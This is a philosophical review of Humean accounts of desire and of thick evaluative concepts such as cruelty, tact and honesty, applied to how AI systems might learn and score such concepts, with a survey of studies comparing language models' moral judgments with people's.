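David Hume wrote that "Reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". Philosophers who call themselves Humeans defend at least two claims. Some say that desires are what move people to act, and others that desires explain what people have normative reason to do. The radio man is much less of a problem for the first claim. If he turns on radios, something in him causes it, and a Humean can call that a desire without claiming that it justifies anything.

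According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Smith holds roughly that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. The reference to belief keeps tics from counting as desires. A woman who stutters tends to act in a way that produces stuttering, but not because she believes that it will. Stampe found a harder case. A nervous tennis player believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault, and the thought makes him serve that way, even though he doesn't want to double-fault. Some philosophers respond that a state counts as a desire only if its function is to produce such actions, which isn't true of the player's belief.

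Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, defends two theses about human beings, rather than about every possible agent. The first is that action requires a desire, and requires no mental state beyond that desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. The second is that reasoning can change someone's desires only if it starts from a desire, a condition that Smith's version of the theory doesn't include.

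On this account desires motivate action, bring pleasure and displeasure, get stronger when people vividly picture their objects, and direct attention. A hungry person who walks into a kitchen and sees a coconut cream pie will notice how delicious it looks, and probably won't notice the wood grain or the hum of the refrigerator. Scanlon would say that the person's attention keeps returning to considerations in favour of eating the pie. Sinhababu agrees about what the person notices, but explains the attention as an effect of a desire that was already there. Sinhababu (2016) extends this account to morality in *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*, responding to John McDowell's argument that virtuous people recognise moral reasons through a kind of perception that doesn't include desire. Sinhababu replies that moral reasons stand out to a virtuous person much as food stands out to a hungry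 one.

Acting from duty is an obvious difficulty for this view. Suppose a teacher has promised to return papers tomorrow, and friends stop by on their way to a party. The teacher stays home to grade and says, "I'm doing what I have to do, not what I want to do." John Searle took the difference between "have to" and "want to" as evidence against the Humean view. Sinhababu explains it by dividing desires into positive desires, which come with delight and disappointment, and aversions, which come with relief and anxiety. The teacher has a positive desire to go to the party and an aversion to breaking the promise, so missing the party seems disappointing and facing the students without their papers seems dreadful.

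An opponent could explain the dread just as well by saying that the teacher believes breaking the promise would be wrong, and that this belief motivates by itself. Sinhababu answers that both sides need aversions in their theories anyway. A man surrounded by bees moves away anxiously, and no moral belief is involved. If aversions can also explain why people act from duty, there's no need for a second kind of motive.

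This is a good argument from simplicity, but it's hard to turn into a test. Sinhababu says that the feelings people have while deliberating are evidence for the theory, and that their absence would count against it. But some people do their duty calmly. On the theory, this is because obligation is too abstract to picture vividly and reliable people rarely imagine failing. Both explanations are plausible, but they leave fairly few feelings that would clearly count against the theory. Opponents can also explain the teacher's aversion to breaking promises by saying that the teacher sees what is bad about letting students down.

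### Reasons that depend on desires

The claim about normative reasons is the more ambitious one. Schroeder (2010) introduces it in *Précis of Slaves of the Passions* with the example of a party where there will be dancing. Ronnie likes to dance and Bradley can't stand it. The dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go, but not for Bradley, and the only difference between them is what they like. According to the Humean theory of reasons, psychological facts like this explain every reason anyone has.

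Schroeder argues that Ronnie's reason is the fact that there will be dancing, and that his desire is a background condition for that fact to count as a reason. The reason therefore need not be a fact about Ronnie. He can think only about the music and the dance floor, without thinking about satisfying a desire. This makes the rival view less appealing, since much of its plausibility comes from the fact that people who deliberate think mostly about their options and not about themselves.

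Critics say that the theory that reasons derive from desires produces too many reasons in some cases and too few in others. Donald Davidson described a man with a yen to drink a can of paint, and the theory seems to imply that he has a reason to drink it. But if it would be wrong to hurt someone, most people think that everyone has a reason not to, including those who don't care. Schroeder answers both objections by distinguishing whether a reason exists from how much it weighs. Many Humeans assume that a reason's weight is proportional to the strength of the desire behind it and to how well the action promotes that desire. Without that assumption, odd reasons like the one to drink paint can exist but weigh very little, and a person can have a weighty reason to do something that serves only a weak desire.

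The reply weakens the mud and radio cases considerably. Quinn's intuition is that the radio man has no reason at all, while a Humean might say that he has one of negligible weight. People's intuitions probably can't tell these apart, since people ordinarily say "there's no reason to do that" in both situations. The reply works less well against the charge of too few reasons. A reason's weight can be adjusted only if some desire supplies the reason, so the theory still has to find a suitable desire in everyone who has a moral reason.

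Hume himself may have been more radical than either. On one reading, he thought rationality doesn't even require people to take the means to their own ends. Desires would then explain what people do without giving them reasons to do it.

### Wanting what one thinks bad

Philosophers with no particular stake in Hume have also resisted Anscombe's requirement. Velleman's *The Guise of the Good* begins, "The agent portrayed in much philosophy of action is, let's face it, a square." Such an agent never does anything on purpose without finding something desirable in it. Velleman thinks this leaves out perverse and despairing people, and his test case is Milton's Satan, who says "Evil, be thou my good". Anscombe had replied that even Satan sees something good in evil, namely the freedom of a will that doesn't submit. Velleman objects that this Satan would love the good and only be dreadfully mistaken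 about it, so he wouldn't be satanic.

Michael Stocker's *Desiring the Bad* (1979) gives more everyday examples. A politician who once cared about suffering people everywhere comes to care only about those close to him. He still believes that it would be good to help the others, but no longer wants to. This shows that people can judge something good without desiring it. That is compatible with Anscombe's claim that people see some good in whatever they desire, because her claim doesn't imply that they desire everything they see as good. Stocker's cases of spite and rage are more damaging to her claim, since people in those moods seem to want to do harm because it is harmful.

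A defender of Anscombe's requirement can say that someone who smashes an ex-partner's favourite vase sees some good in getting even, and that may well be true of most people who do this. But if anything that appeals to anyone counts as a form of good, the requirement no longer excludes much, and the man with the mud could meet it too.

Still, the vase-smasher usually has a clear idea of what is bad about the act, and is attracted to it because it will be cruel or humiliating. Cases like this count against the view that people always see what they want as good, but they are no evidence that people want things without using evaluative concepts. Animals are better evidence for that. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, rats seem to want to get away from cats without representing anything as good, and it is fair to ask why human desires should be so different.

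### Feeling like it

Ruth Chang takes a position between the two camps. She agrees with Scanlon and Raz that many reasons come from what is valuable about the options, but holds that some come from the person. Simply feeling like a pear rather than an apple can be a reason to take the pear. Chang also thinks that people can create reasons through acts of will, for example by committing to one career over another. She gives such reasons a special role in hard choices.

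Smithies and Weiss defend a stronger version of the idea about feelings. They agree with Quinn that the radio man has no reason to turn on radios. Quinn thought that to have a reason, the man would need to think that turning on radios leads to something good. Smithies and Weiss think a feeling of attraction would be enough. If the man felt drawn to turning on radios for its own sake, he would have some reason to do it. If he felt drawn to it only because he hated silence, the attraction would add nothing to the reason his aversion to silence already gave him.

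Scanlon would ask how such a feeling differs from a mere urge. Smithies and Weiss answer that attraction presents its object in a positive light, while compulsion presents it only as inevitable. Someone with an irresistible urge to vomit needn't see anything attractive about vomiting. They even accept that the man with a yen for paint has a reason to drink it, though his reason not to get sick is much stronger.

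If they are right, some preferences don't need an evaluative judgment. Their example of a standing aversion to the taste of tomatoes is a good one. A person at a salad bar who dislikes tomatoes can rationally skip them without thinking about them or believing there is anything wrong with them. Explaining that choice in terms of honesty, health or cruelty would be a mistake.

### What a desire to be honest is a desire for

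Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the dispute open. They count desires, evaluative judgments and acts of will as possible reasons, such as the desire to avoid pain, the judgment that a film is artistic enough to be worth watching, and the intention to pursue a particular career. They argue that even if every reason is a desire or a belief, one still has to say what that desire or belief is about. Someone who wants to be honest and helpful can't act on that desire without applying the concepts of honesty and helpfulness.

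Suppose a woman discovers that the car she bought a week ago burns oil, and she puts it up for sale. A buyer asks about the engine, and she could truthfully say that it has never failed to start. She wants above all to be honest, but that desire doesn't tell her whether to give this answer. The answer is fine if honesty only rules out saying false things, but not if it also rules out misleading people. Two sellers with equally strong desires to be honest could answer differently just because they understand honesty differently.

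Sinhababu's own theory allows for this step. A conscientious person's aversion to doing wrong affects what she does by combining with a belief that a particular action would be wrong. The action constitutes the wrongdoing rather than causing it in the way that flicking a switch causes a radio to play. The seller needs a belief of the same kind, that giving this answer would be dishonest, and she can't form it without some grasp of what dishonesty is.

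So an AI system that models her has to work out which answers she would count as honest, as well as assign a number to how much she values honesty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach this conclusion without having to show that Hume was wrong, but it applies only to desires whose objects are evaluative. A system that predicts what someone will take from a salad bar may need to know only that they don't like tomatoes.

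## What evaluative concepts such as honesty and cruelty contain

The woman selling her car can't act on her wish to be honest unless she can tell which answers would be dishonest. Perhaps she needs only a description, such as "saying something she believes to be false", and an aversion to whatever fits it. If so, a system could learn the description from examples and treat the aversion as a separate weight. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether evaluative concepts can be split in this way, and the answer affects what data a machine would need to learn them.

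Bernard Williams introduced the label "thick" for these concepts in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), with examples such as treachery, brutality and courage. He called them both "world-guided" and "action-guiding". Whether an act is brutal depends on what happened, and if it is brutal, people often have a reason to do something, such as stop it. Pekka Väyrynen points out that being world-guided doesn't separate thick concepts from thin ones very cleanly, because many philosophers think that whether something is good also depends on how the world is. Honesty may be a borderline case, as Frank Jackson suggested that it could be vague whether "honest" is partly evaluative or purely descriptive.

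### Taking a concept apart

In 1958, Philippa Foot argued that a description can be enough to establish an evaluation. If a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect, she thought it would be inconsistent to accept that description and deny that the remark is rude. On this view, a machine that could detect offence and disrespect could also detect rudeness.

But the same reasoning works for words whose values many people reject. By that reasoning, a dance that is an overt sexual display is lewd, and therefore bad in a way. Yet many people would agree that a carnival dance is an overt sexual display and see nothing bad about it, and they aren't contradicting themselves.

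R. M. Hare treated the description and the evaluation as separate parts of an evaluative concept. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, sets out such an analysis of "tactful". An act is tactful if and only if it has certain non-evaluative properties, which she calls T, and is good because it has them. Hare also held that anyone who judges one act good for being T must judge every other T act good too, so T picks out exactly the acts that the person would call tactful.

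In Simon Blackburn's version, the attitude helps determine whom the word applies to. His example is the word "fat", said with a sneer. People who sneer at fatness might not use the word this way for the tenor Luciano Pavarotti, even though he fits the description, because they admire him so much in other ways. Roberts argues that this differs from Hare's view only if no finite set of rules determines when the sneer is called for. Otherwise one could add the rules to the description, and the description alone would again pick out exactly the right people.

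In a 2009 paper, Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka argue that calling a distribution of goods "just" means that it is good because of some properties it has as a distribution, but that the meaning of "just" doesn't specify which properties. Someone who knows what "just" means still has to decide whether equal shares or shares according to need make a distribution good.

Elstein and Hurka's analysis of courage contains a second evaluation. On their analysis, a courageous act is good because the agent accepts harm, or a risk of harm, for the sake of goods that outweigh it, so no one can pick out courageous acts without deciding which goals are good. A bank robber who runs at armed guards isn't courageous by this standard, although many people would call him brave, so the details may need more work. Elstein and Hurka offered their formulas as sketches of what this kind of analysis can do.

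These accounts are attractive because, if correct, they would explain a very large number of thick concepts using only ordinary descriptions and a few thin concepts like good and bad.

### McDowell's outsider

The best-known challenge to such accounts comes from a 1981 paper by John McDowell. He imagines a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who doesn't share the community's evaluative outlook. The argument that philosophers usually draw from the paper goes like this:

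1. If a concept consists of an attitude plus a description that fits exactly the right cases, an outsider could learn to apply it without understanding why insiders approve or disapprove of those cases.
2. An outsider couldn't do this well enough to get new cases right.
3. So the concept doesn't consist of an attitude plus such a description.

It is hard to say what all cases of cruelty have in common without using the concept of cruelty. It is cruel to starve a dog, mock someone's stammer, raise false hopes for fun, or refuse to speak to a child for a week. Only some of these cause physical pain, and some are failures to act. A dentist may also cause more pain than a bully without being cruel.

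Philosophers call a concept shapeless if the things it applies to have no real similarity that one could describe without evaluating them. If cruelty is shapeless, the only thing all cruel acts have in common is that they are cruel. McDowell thinks that even if someone coined a neutral word for the same acts, people might be able to learn it only by first mastering "cruel", so his point isn't that English happens to lack such a word.

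McDowell argues that this is compatible with supervenience, the principle that two things can't differ evaluatively unless they also differ in some other way. If one remark is cruel and another isn't, there must be some difference in the words, the motive or the circumstances. But on his view, the principle doesn't guarantee that all the cruel cases have a feature in common. A reader given a very long list of cruel acts, described in neutral terms, might still have no idea how to continue it.

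Roberts argues that the outsider argument refutes fewer accounts than people often suppose. It works against Hare's account, in which the description is meant to fit exactly the right cases. Blackburn's description isn't meant to do that, and Elstein and Hurka deny only that the word's meaning supplies such a description. Both accounts can divide the concept into parts and still allow that an outsider would get new cases wrong.

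Williams held that the descriptive and evaluative parts of such concepts can't be separated. Roberts thinks a defender of this view must make two further claims. The first is that calling an act tactful is an evaluation in its own right, not a way of calling the act good. The second is that no true and useful general principles specify what tactful acts are like, so people have to judge each case by its own features.

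It is then unclear what makes "tactful" and "good" both evaluative. One proposal is that being cruel is a way of being bad, just as being red is a way of being coloured rather than being coloured plus something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts* raises the problem that nothing can be both red all over and yellow all over, but an act can be both selfish and brutal.

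Shapelessness also has surprisingly little direct support. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen found no direct argument for it in the literature, and he notes that McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice against it. The strongest conclusion he found anyone explicitly defending was that evaluative concepts are shapeless for all we know, and he replies that they might also not be, for all we know.

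Väyrynen also argues that shapelessness, if it exists, isn't special to values. Different pains may have no similarity that one could describe in non-psychological terms, and the same may be true of beliefs, for example because different physical states can play the same role in different creatures. If so, a learner given only physical descriptions could fail to learn "belief" for much the same reason that it failed to learn "cruel". Describing the examples in a richer vocabulary might solve both problems.

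### Learning from finitely many cases

After hearing people call a few dozen things cruel, a child starts using the word for new things and mostly agrees with adults. Jackson, Pettit and Smith, in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), argue that learning of this kind requires a pattern in the cases, because without one the agreement about new cases would be a coincidence.

They take the pattern to be descriptive, and they use a broken promise to illustrate how new descriptive facts change our judgments. When we hear that someone broke a promise, we may judge that the act was wrong. We then learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and decide that it was right. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and return to our first verdict.

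Their argument can hold even if the pattern is long and nobody can state it. People recognise faces without being able to write down how they do it. Moral concepts might likewise follow a pattern that is complicated but learnable from enough examples.

This argument is very strong against the view that cruel acts have nothing in common. But McDowell thinks that they do have something in common, which people can see once they share the community's outlook. To refute him, Jackson, Pettit and Smith also need the premise that the pattern learners pick up is descriptive. The broken promise doesn't establish this premise, because McDowell already accepts that verdicts depend on descriptive facts and can still deny that all the wrong acts resemble one another in descriptive terms.

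Children also have relevant reactions before they learn evaluative words. A child who first hears the word "cruel" has probably been mocked and disliked it, and probably gets upset when an animal cries. A few dozen examples may be enough to teach the word only because the child already reacts to them much as other people do. A creature with different reactions might see the same examples and apply the word to new cases quite differently.

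A defender of descriptive patterns could respond by including these reactions in the pattern. Cruel acts might be the ones that produce a certain reaction in people who know the facts. Cruelty would then have a descriptive pattern, as long as one could describe the reaction and the right conditions for it without using evaluative terms. It's not obvious that one could. If the reaction has to be justified horror, for example, the description still relies on an evaluative term, "justified".

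### A tactful interruption

The disagreement has consequences for a learner that sees only descriptive data. Suppose a machine gets thousands of neutral descriptions of conversations, each with a label saying whether someone acted tactfully. The philosophers' positions imply different things about how well it could do:

| Position | Could the machine learn to apply "tactful" to new cases? |
|---|---|
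| Hare | Yes, because some neutral description fits exactly the right cases |
| Blackburn | Partly, but no rule would cover all the exceptions |
| Elstein and Hurka | Possible in principle, but unlikely unless it also learns what people consider good |
| McDowell | No, it would keep making mistakes that insiders wouldn't make |
| Jackson, Pettit and Smith | Yes, if the descriptions and examples are rich enough |

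Roberts mentions a good test case, interrupting people, which is usually impolite but can be tactful if it saves them from a blunder. For example, a dinner guest might start to ask the host how his wife is, not knowing that she left him last week, and another guest might cut in loudly to ask for the salt.

If the descriptions record only who spoke, how loudly, and whether they waited their turn, the machine will probably misjudge the interruption, because in most of its examples tactful people will have been quiet and let others finish. Ruth Chang makes a related objection to AI designs that replace values with non-evaluative proxies. But the case becomes much easier if the descriptions also include what each guest knows and how the host would feel. The interruption spares two people embarrassment, and "embarrassment" describes a state of mind. So far, the case supports the call for better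 descriptions more than it supports McDowell.

Now suppose the first guest is about to tell a hospital manager that the host, a surgeon, has been operating while drunk. The interruption spares the host just as much embarrassment. Some people would still call it tactful, but others would call it a cover-up and deny that it is tactful. To decide, one has to consider whether the host ought to be spared this embarrassment.

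More labelled examples could teach the machine to treat danger to patients as an exception. Then it might need to learn what to do when the story about the surgeon is only a rumour, or when the manager already knows. Jackson, Pettit and Smith would expect these corrections to add up to a complicated pattern. McDowell would expect new corrections to keep appearing, connected only by an understanding of tact. It's hard to see how a finite test could settle the disagreement, because a machine that passes might fail on the next case, and one that fails might only need more data.

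The two sides would probably give a developer similar advice. On either view, it should help to have richer descriptions and information about what people think is worth protecting. Language models already have a lot of both, because they learn from text in which people often call things tactful or cruel and argue about it. McDowell's argument concerns an outsider who sees only neutral descriptions. A language model is more like someone who has read much of what insiders wrote, and the argument doesn't establish how well such a reader would apply the concepts.

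### Evaluation as a background assumption

On most of these accounts, the evaluation is part of what a thick word means, and some linguistic evidence supports this. It sounds contradictory to say that making fun of an insecure person is cruel and not bad in any way, and Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter's 2021 study of such statements had results consistent with that impression.

Väyrynen thinks that speakers usually convey the evaluation by using the word, without it being part of the word's meaning. His best evidence comes from words like "chaste". People who reject the sexual morality behind the word are as reluctant to say "Isolde isn't chaste" or to ask "Is Isolde chaste?" as they are to say "Isolde is chaste". If the praise were simply part of what speakers assert about Isolde when they call her chaste, these people could avoid it by denying that she is chaste or by asking whether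 she is.

People can also use these words while setting the evaluation aside. In an example from Matti Eklund, someone says that a carnival was fun but not lewd, and hopes it will be lewd next year. The speaker apparently means "lewd" literally but doesn't condemn anything.

Väyrynen thinks the evaluation is normally a background assumption. Everyone knows that people who call things lewd mostly disapprove of them, so listeners take the disapproval for granted until someone challenges it. This explains both kinds of example. Brent Kyle, who thinks the evaluation is part of the meaning, explains the reluctance differently. Saying that Isolde isn't chaste suggests that she is unchaste, and asking whether she is chaste suggests that she might be, which makes little sense to someone who thinks nothing is chaste. Kyle needs two explanations where Väyrynen needs one, but Väyrynen's case relies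 partly on sentences like the one about the carnival, which some English speakers find unnatural.

If Väyrynen is right, a system could learn what people apply "lewd" to without sharing or even knowing what they usually think of those things. Learning what the word applies to may still be hard. Väyrynen thinks thick words rarely have neutral paraphrases, partly because they depend so much on context. For instance, how offensive a remark must be to count as rude may vary from one setting to another.

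The evaluation can also change with context. "Frugal" is usually a compliment, but Blackburn points out that it is a criticism of someone whose main job is to provide hospitality. The Evaluate stage of the Evaluate, Commensurate, Decide model therefore can't count frugality as a plus in every context.

### Whose use to learn

People who use the same word may still disagree about what it covers, as the two car sellers do about honesty. A few well-chosen questions might show which view a person holds, but choosing them requires some understanding of the concept. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make this point about integrity in *Full-Stack Alignment*. To find out whether people value integrity, researchers have to ask about particular trade-offs, such as truth-telling against kindness, and they need some understanding of integrity to know which trade-offs to ask about.

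Other disagreements are about the evaluation. An atheist may know exactly which jokes believers call blasphemous and see nothing wrong with them. Blackburn objects to men who find an infantile, unthreatening manner attractive in adult women and call them "cute" for it. He thinks this criticism requires separating the manner from the admiration, so that one can accept that a woman has the manner but deny that it is admirable. Defenders of inseparability can answer that "cute" still implies a rough description, and that a critic can deny that anything fitting that description deserves admiration in an adult.

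Disputes like these complicate labelling. Suppose that being good in a certain way is part of what "chaste" means, and that sexual restraint isn't good in that way. Then nothing is chaste, and the correct label for every example is "no". Eklund thinks this is the wrong result even for words whose values we should reject. Such labels would also be useless for predicting what people do. A developer would do better to record which things a group of speakers calls chaste and, separately, how each person feels about them. This works in practice even if Väyrynen is wrong about what these words mean.

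A model of one person's decisions should represent how that person uses an evaluative concept. If a devout woman refuses to see a film because she considers it blasphemous, the model needs to include what she counts as blasphemy and how strongly she objects to it. The concept may have no effect on her atheist brother's decision to see the same film. A model that averaged their labels and attitudes would wrongly predict mild disapproval from both.

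Few people will label enough examples to teach a system their own version of a concept, so the system would have to start from some community's use and adjust it. The choice of community then matters a great deal. Edelman and colleagues, who propose structured "thick models of value" as an alternative to preferences and plain text, mention AI moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs. They don't say how often this happens, but it could happen if a moderator learned only the majority's use of a slur, because it would then treat every use as an insult, including friendly uses among members of the minority.

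A moderator also applies one standard to everybody, so it can't adopt each user's concept. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who want the people affected to agree on such standards, warn against confusing judgments about a particular norm with overall preferences. For a rule against rudeness, developers should ask people whether a comment is rude rather than which comment they prefer, since people sometimes prefer a rude comment that is funny or true. Even after people agree on the rule, they may disagree about which comments break it and would need some way to settle those cases.

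Communities also give concepts up. Williams thought that people often abandon their traditional concepts when they step back and ask whether to keep using them. Väyrynen replies that people may keep a concept but stop using it to praise or condemn. In either case, a model that learned "chaste" from decades of old text could keep treating chastity as a merit after people had stopped caring about it. Developers could check for this by asking people today whether they would use the word themselves and whether they would mean it as praise.

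## How a system can judge whether an evaluative concept applies

After a developer has decided whose idea of helpfulness a system should learn, the system still has to judge how helpful a particular action is. It does this in the Evaluate stage of the Evaluate, Commensurate, Decide model, where the result might be "helpful to degree 0.7".

A helpfulness score of 0.7 could mean that a reply solves most of someone's problem, that it has a 70% chance of solving all of it, or that seven people in ten would call it helpful. Developers have to choose one meaning, since the choice determines what would count as a mistake. For example, a reply that seven people in ten call helpful might still solve nobody's problem, so 0.7 would be right in the third sense but wrong in the first.

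A developer can produce such numbers by treating helpfulness as a feature, by writing out a procedure for judging it, or by asking a language model.

### Concepts as features in a reward function

A reward function built on features usually looks like this:

$$R(x) = w \cdot \varphi(x) = w_1\varphi_1(x) + w_2\varphi_2(x) + \dots + w_k\varphi_k(x)$$

Here $x$ is an option, each $\varphi_j(x)$ is its score on one concept, and $w_j$ is how much that concept counts. Suppose a reply scores 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.9 on honesty, and the weights are 2 and 3. Its reward is 1.4 + 2.7 = 4.1. A more helpful but less honest reply, with scores of 1.0 and 0.6, gets 3.8. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge would prefer the more honest reply with probability 0.57.

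The formula assumes that concepts trade off at a constant rate. With these weights, 0.3 of extra helpfulness always makes up for 0.2 of lost honesty, whether the reply was very honest to begin with or already mostly false. The formula also assumes that each concept contributes separately, so helpfulness adds as much to the score of a reply that helps someone forge a signature as to one that helps someone fix a bicycle. Developers can relax both assumptions by adding terms for combinations of concepts, or by replacing the sum with a neural network.

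The problem of $\varphi$ is harder to avoid, because the formula takes the scores as given. A developer could fit $\varphi$ to people's labels, but would still have to choose its inputs. Reply length and the number of apologies are easy to measure, but a long, apologetic reply may be unhelpful.

### Procedures for helpfulness and novelty

For helpfulness, the two steps that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, inferring the other person's goal and checking the action against it, could be written as:

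$$\text{helpfulness}(a) = \sum_g P(g \mid \text{behaviour})\,\Delta(a, g)$$

The first factor is the probability that the person has goal $g$, given what they have done so far. The second is how far the action $a$ advances that goal, on a scale from −1 to 1.

In an invented example, a woman with her arms full of files stands outside a closed office, and a passer-by opens the door for her. At first, she seems equally likely to want to go in or to be waiting for someone. But she keeps glancing at the handle, which she would do with probability 0.7 if she wanted to go in and 0.3 if she were waiting. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants to go in rises to 0.7. Opening the door advances that goal fully and the other not at all, so it is helpful to degree 0.7.

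If she were trying to keep a dog inside the office, opening the door would score −1. The door opens the same way in both cases, so a system could not tell a helpful opening from an unhelpful one by measuring the movement alone.

Someone still has to decide which goals count. A student who asks a chatbot for a homework answer wants to finish tonight, but probably also wants to pass the exam. A procedure that counts only the immediate goal would rate giving the answer as very helpful, and many teachers would disagree.

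Novelty also depends on context. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that judging whether a research paper is novel means comparing its contributions with what the field already knows. The same paper could be novel if published in 1990 but not if published in 2000.

A procedure for judging novelty might list a paper's claims, find the closest known result for each, and score how much they differ. Suppose three claims score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The average is 0.33, which makes the paper look derivative. A reviewer who thinks one new idea is enough would use the maximum instead and give the paper 0.7. A better search program would improve the comparisons, but it wouldn't settle whether people mean the average or the maximum by "novel".

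### What if everybody did that?

Psychologists have tested a procedure of this kind for universalizability, which concerns what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same thing. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) told people about a lake where twenty holidaymakers fish sustainably. A new hook would let each of them catch many more fish. If fewer than three people start using it, nothing bad will happen, but if more than seven do, the fish population will collapse by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will.

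In one version of the story, nobody else wants to catch more fish. In another, everyone else does, but each has decided against it out of concern for the fish. John does the same thing in both versions, with the same consequences, but 76% of people found his action acceptable when nobody else was interested and only 44% when everybody was. These figures come from 608 people and combine the fishing story with similar ones about mushrooms, birds, rabbits and clams.

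Levine and colleagues model the judgment as a comparison between two imagined worlds, one where nobody acts and one where everyone acts who would like to:

$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\tau\,(U(0) - U(n_i)) + \beta}}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of people who would act if they felt free to, and $U(n)$ is how well things go overall if $n$ people act. The parameter $\tau$ sets how strongly the difference affects the judgment, and $\beta$ is a general leaning for or against acceptance. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but becoming one is still acceptable under the model because it counts only interested people, and most people aren't interested.

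When nobody else is interested, $U(n_i)$ is about the same as $U(0)$, and an acceptance rate of 76% implies a $\beta$ of −1.15. To bring acceptance down to 44%, the loss of the fish has to add 1.39 to the exponent. Two free parameters can always fit two percentages, so this fit doesn't test the formula.

A better test removes the threshold. In a further experiment with 250 people, all the neighbours were interested in the hook but personally committed to traditional fishing. When no number of hooks could harm the fish, 93% accepted John's action, compared with 51% when more than five would wipe out the fish. The neighbours behaved identically in both versions, so a local norm against the hook can't explain the difference.

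People also considered everyone's welfare, not only John's. In another story, John ran tour boats and wanted to use a motor oil that would destroy the fish if too many people used it. He had little to lose himself, but acceptance fell from 71% to 42% when the fishermen also wanted to use the oil.

Participants disagreed a good deal more than these averages show. When Levine and colleagues varied the number of interested people for each participant, 55% always accepted John's action and 18% never did. The other 27% changed their answers, mostly where the number of interested people passed the harm threshold. These percentages describe fairly attentive readers, because the team excluded half of its 700 recruits for failing control questions. To predict one person's judgment, a system would need to know both how universalizing works and whether that person does it at all.

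The formula also doesn't specify which rule to universalize. "Everyone may use the hook" fits what John does, but so does "everyone named John may use the hook", which is probably harmless. People may also not be imagining consequences in exactly this way. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of related research, compares universalizing to working out what a whole community could agree to, and Levine and colleagues say they can't tell these possibilities apart from their experiments.

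The participants also had all the information the procedure uses, including the location of the threshold and the number of interested people. A system that watches someone pick flowers in a park would have to estimate these. And somebody has to write a separate procedure for each concept, which may be impossible for concepts like cruelty or tact if they are shapeless, as some philosophers claim.

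### What a language model can learn from text

A developer can describe an option to a language model and ask how helpful, cruel or tactful it is, instead of writing a procedure to judge this. Whether the answer can be trusted at all depends partly on whether a system can learn from text what such words mean.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that text alone isn't enough. They imagined an octopus that learns to use words correctly by eavesdropping on two people's conversation. If the octopus had to find a coconut, its skill with the word wouldn't help, because it has never connected the word with the object.

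Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that most words don't get their meaning from reference. They defend conceptual role theory, the view that a concept's meaning lies mostly in its relations to other concepts. Something is a postage stamp, roughly, because people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. A stamp could be made of clear glass or consist of a barcode, and intelligent ants might use pheromones.

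If that is right, text contains much of the evidence a learner needs. People's concepts shape what they write, so a system that learns to predict their writing can recover some of the relations between those concepts. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to building a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, which works because gravity causes that movement. They also cite a study in which a model trained on text recovered much of the geometry of colours without seeing any colours.

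The argument fits evaluative words fairly well. Piantadosi and Hill give "justice" as an example of a word with no discernible referent. A model can learn from text that cruelty usually involves suffering, that people blame each other for it, and that someone can be cruel to be kind.

Still, a system could know all this and misjudge whether a particular joke was cruel. Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that language models capture human concepts perfectly, and they mention a gap in models' knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's use of words. That gap matters especially for judging helpfulness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Comparing models' judgments with people's gives more useful evidence about evaluative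 words.

### Comparing models' judgments with people's

Models can agree closely with people on broad moral questions. In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) asked 20 models how acceptable various kinds of behaviour are in different countries, and compared the answers with World Values Survey data on 19 topics in 55 countries. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, reached a correlation of 0.90. Across all models, the average correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for non-Western ones.

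A correlation of 0.90 is less impressive than it looks because it covers topics and countries together. If people nearly everywhere condemn theft more than divorce, a model that has learned this pattern will score well without capturing much about any one country. The correlation also depends on how the model is asked. Mohammadi and colleagues got higher correlations by having models reason briefly and then give a number than by comparing the probabilities a model assigned to phrases such as "morally good" and "morally bad". The average gain was 0.10 on the World Values Survey and 0.17 on a Pew Research Center survey.

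Models' moral judgments also vary with the language of the question, as *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found for 13 open-weight models across six languages. *Lessons Without Borders* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that this variation reflects cultural sensitivity. When people and models drew morals from the same stories in different languages, nearly all the models varied significantly less than people did. For one story, the word "justice" appeared in 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals.

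Models can also miss small changes in wording that matter a great deal to people. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), four models closely matched people's ratings of 30 moral scenarios. The researchers then changed a few words in each scenario. People considered it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than wrongfully convicted ones, but the models largely rated the two campaigns as equally moral. Testing only the original 30 scenarios would not have revealed this difference. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, which are now old, and newer models may well do better.

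The most relevant comparison for the Evaluate stage is *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026). Wu and Dreher asked five models and two groups of people (125 and 742) to evaluate a physician who discovered fraudulent billing and either stayed silent or reported it to a hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models ranked the physician's moral character in the same order as people, but portrayed the whistleblowers as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did.

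These models might be enough for a developer who wants only the ranking, but someone building an Evaluate stage needs the separate judgments of helpfulness and self-interest, and the models differed from people on those judgments.

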